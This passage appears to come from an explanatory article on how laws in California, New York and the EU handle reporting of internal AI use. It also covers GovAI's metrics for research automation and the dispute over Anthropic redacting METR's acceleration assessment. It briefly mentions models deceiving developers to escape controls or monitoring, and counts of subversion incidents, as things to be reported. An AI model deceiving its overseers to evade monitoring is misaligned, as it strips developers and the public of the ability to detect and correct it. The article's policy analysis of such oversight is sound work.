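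For this reason the paper recommends reading the metrics together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone. The paper also advises companies to compare safety research with capability research, for instance by asking teams in both areas how much AI helps them. If agents made a laboratory's training research three times as productive but its safety research only 1.5 times as productive, safety research would be falling behind.

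The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 mainly show how much their staff use AI. Under GovAI's scheme, these figures cover the extent of automation fairly well but hardly cover the oversight gap.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Unusually, it covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If AI progress became twice as fast, each three-month interval would contain as much progress as six months did before.

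The summaries go to the state, and the public cannot read them. The law also doesn't specify which indicators companies must include, so a developer can describe its risk assessment without giving its rate of progress or the share of research that AI does. On these indicators, Anthropic's filing for investors gave more information than SB 53 required it to disclose to Californians.

The law is more specific about subversion. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GovAI's metric would include many smaller attempts. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymized summary of the reports, which resembles the paper's proposal that governments collect sensitive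 figures confidentially and release industry-wide totals.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Faster reporting helps most when something has visibly gone wrong, but it would not reveal that a research programme had tripled its speed without an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most of these duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act's introductory text exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, as long as nobody's rights are affected. One could argue that a model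 which builds the company's next product is essential to that product, but until a regulator or court decides, a developer can argue that it is not, if the model itself is never sold.

In September, Chan and colleagues complained that reporting rules cover internal use inadequately or fail to name the indicators. California's rules have the second problem, since they cover internal use but leave the indicators to the company. Europe's may have the first, since it is uncertain whether they cover a model that remains inside the laboratory at all.

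Once Anthropic is a listed company, it will also have to tell shareholders about matters important to its business. These rules protect investors, so they may not require it to disclose a fact that matters greatly for public safety but doesn't affect the share price. Shareholders who wanted more disclosure would have little power to get it. According to Observer, Anthropic's seven co-founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust would elect most of the board.

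### The dispute over redaction

McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. His argument has some merit. If one company discovered that a particular way of organising agents doubled its research speed, and an evaluator published the method to warn the public, five rivals might adopt it within months and create the same danger.

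NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes McCandlish as saying that, because most research happens inside frontier laboratories, outsiders find it hard "to get a strong sense" of how fast progress is accelerating. Redaction makes this problem worse. McCandlish called METR's work a good illustration of why independent evaluators are useful.

His defence fits some kinds of evidence much better than others. A description of which training methods agents improved could help a rival, but a rival couldn't learn Anthropic's methods from the measured acceleration of 1.97, the number of subversion incidents, or the share of risky changes that people review. These numbers still carry some risk, since a rival that learns its competitor has doubled its pace may invest more in automation. But METR published its estimate of a doubling anyway, so any effect the headline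 figure has on rivals has already occurred.

Commercial interest also makes it harder to take the defence entirely on trust. According to Observer, Anthropic and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion in the share offering. A company in that position gains from keeping its methods secret whether or not secrecy makes the world safer, and outsiders can't tell whether it blacked out a page for safety or for commercial reasons. McCandlish may well be sincere, but a sincere executive can still be too quick to judge that a commercially valuable detail is dangerous.

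The redactions make the evidence considerably harder for outsiders to check. NDTV reports that they limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. They also prevent readers from settling the disagreement between Ord and Shlegeris. METR found a miscounted survey answer when it examined the February report, but only Anthropic and METR could catch any similar error in the redacted part of METR's own assessment.

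One compromise is to give an independent reviewer everything and the public a shorter version. Anthropic did this with its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, giving an unredacted version to METR (2026), which published its own review in March. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate sections on redactions and on external review, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. Selection is a weak point in any such arrangement, because METR can examine a company's records only if that company invites it.

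A redaction is also less harmful if readers know what is missing. Anthropic's February Risk Report lists one appendix in its contents as "Appendix redacted", so readers can tell that something was removed but not whether it concerned security, biology or the pace of research. METR's November assessment did better by including a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, which lets readers see where they are relying on METR's judgement. California's law requires something similar for the documents it makes companies publish. A developer may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without disclosing the information itself, and keep the full version for five years.

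Some of the secrecy could become unnecessary over time. A training method that gives a company an advantage in October may be common knowledge a year later, and the old evidence could then show whether METR had judged the pace correctly. This would help little with decisions in 2026, and if progress keeps accelerating, even a one-year delay could be too long. For decisions that can't wait, GovAI's paper proposes that companies share the most sensitive metrics with a small group, such as auditors or senior government officials. That group would at least include someone the company had not chosen.
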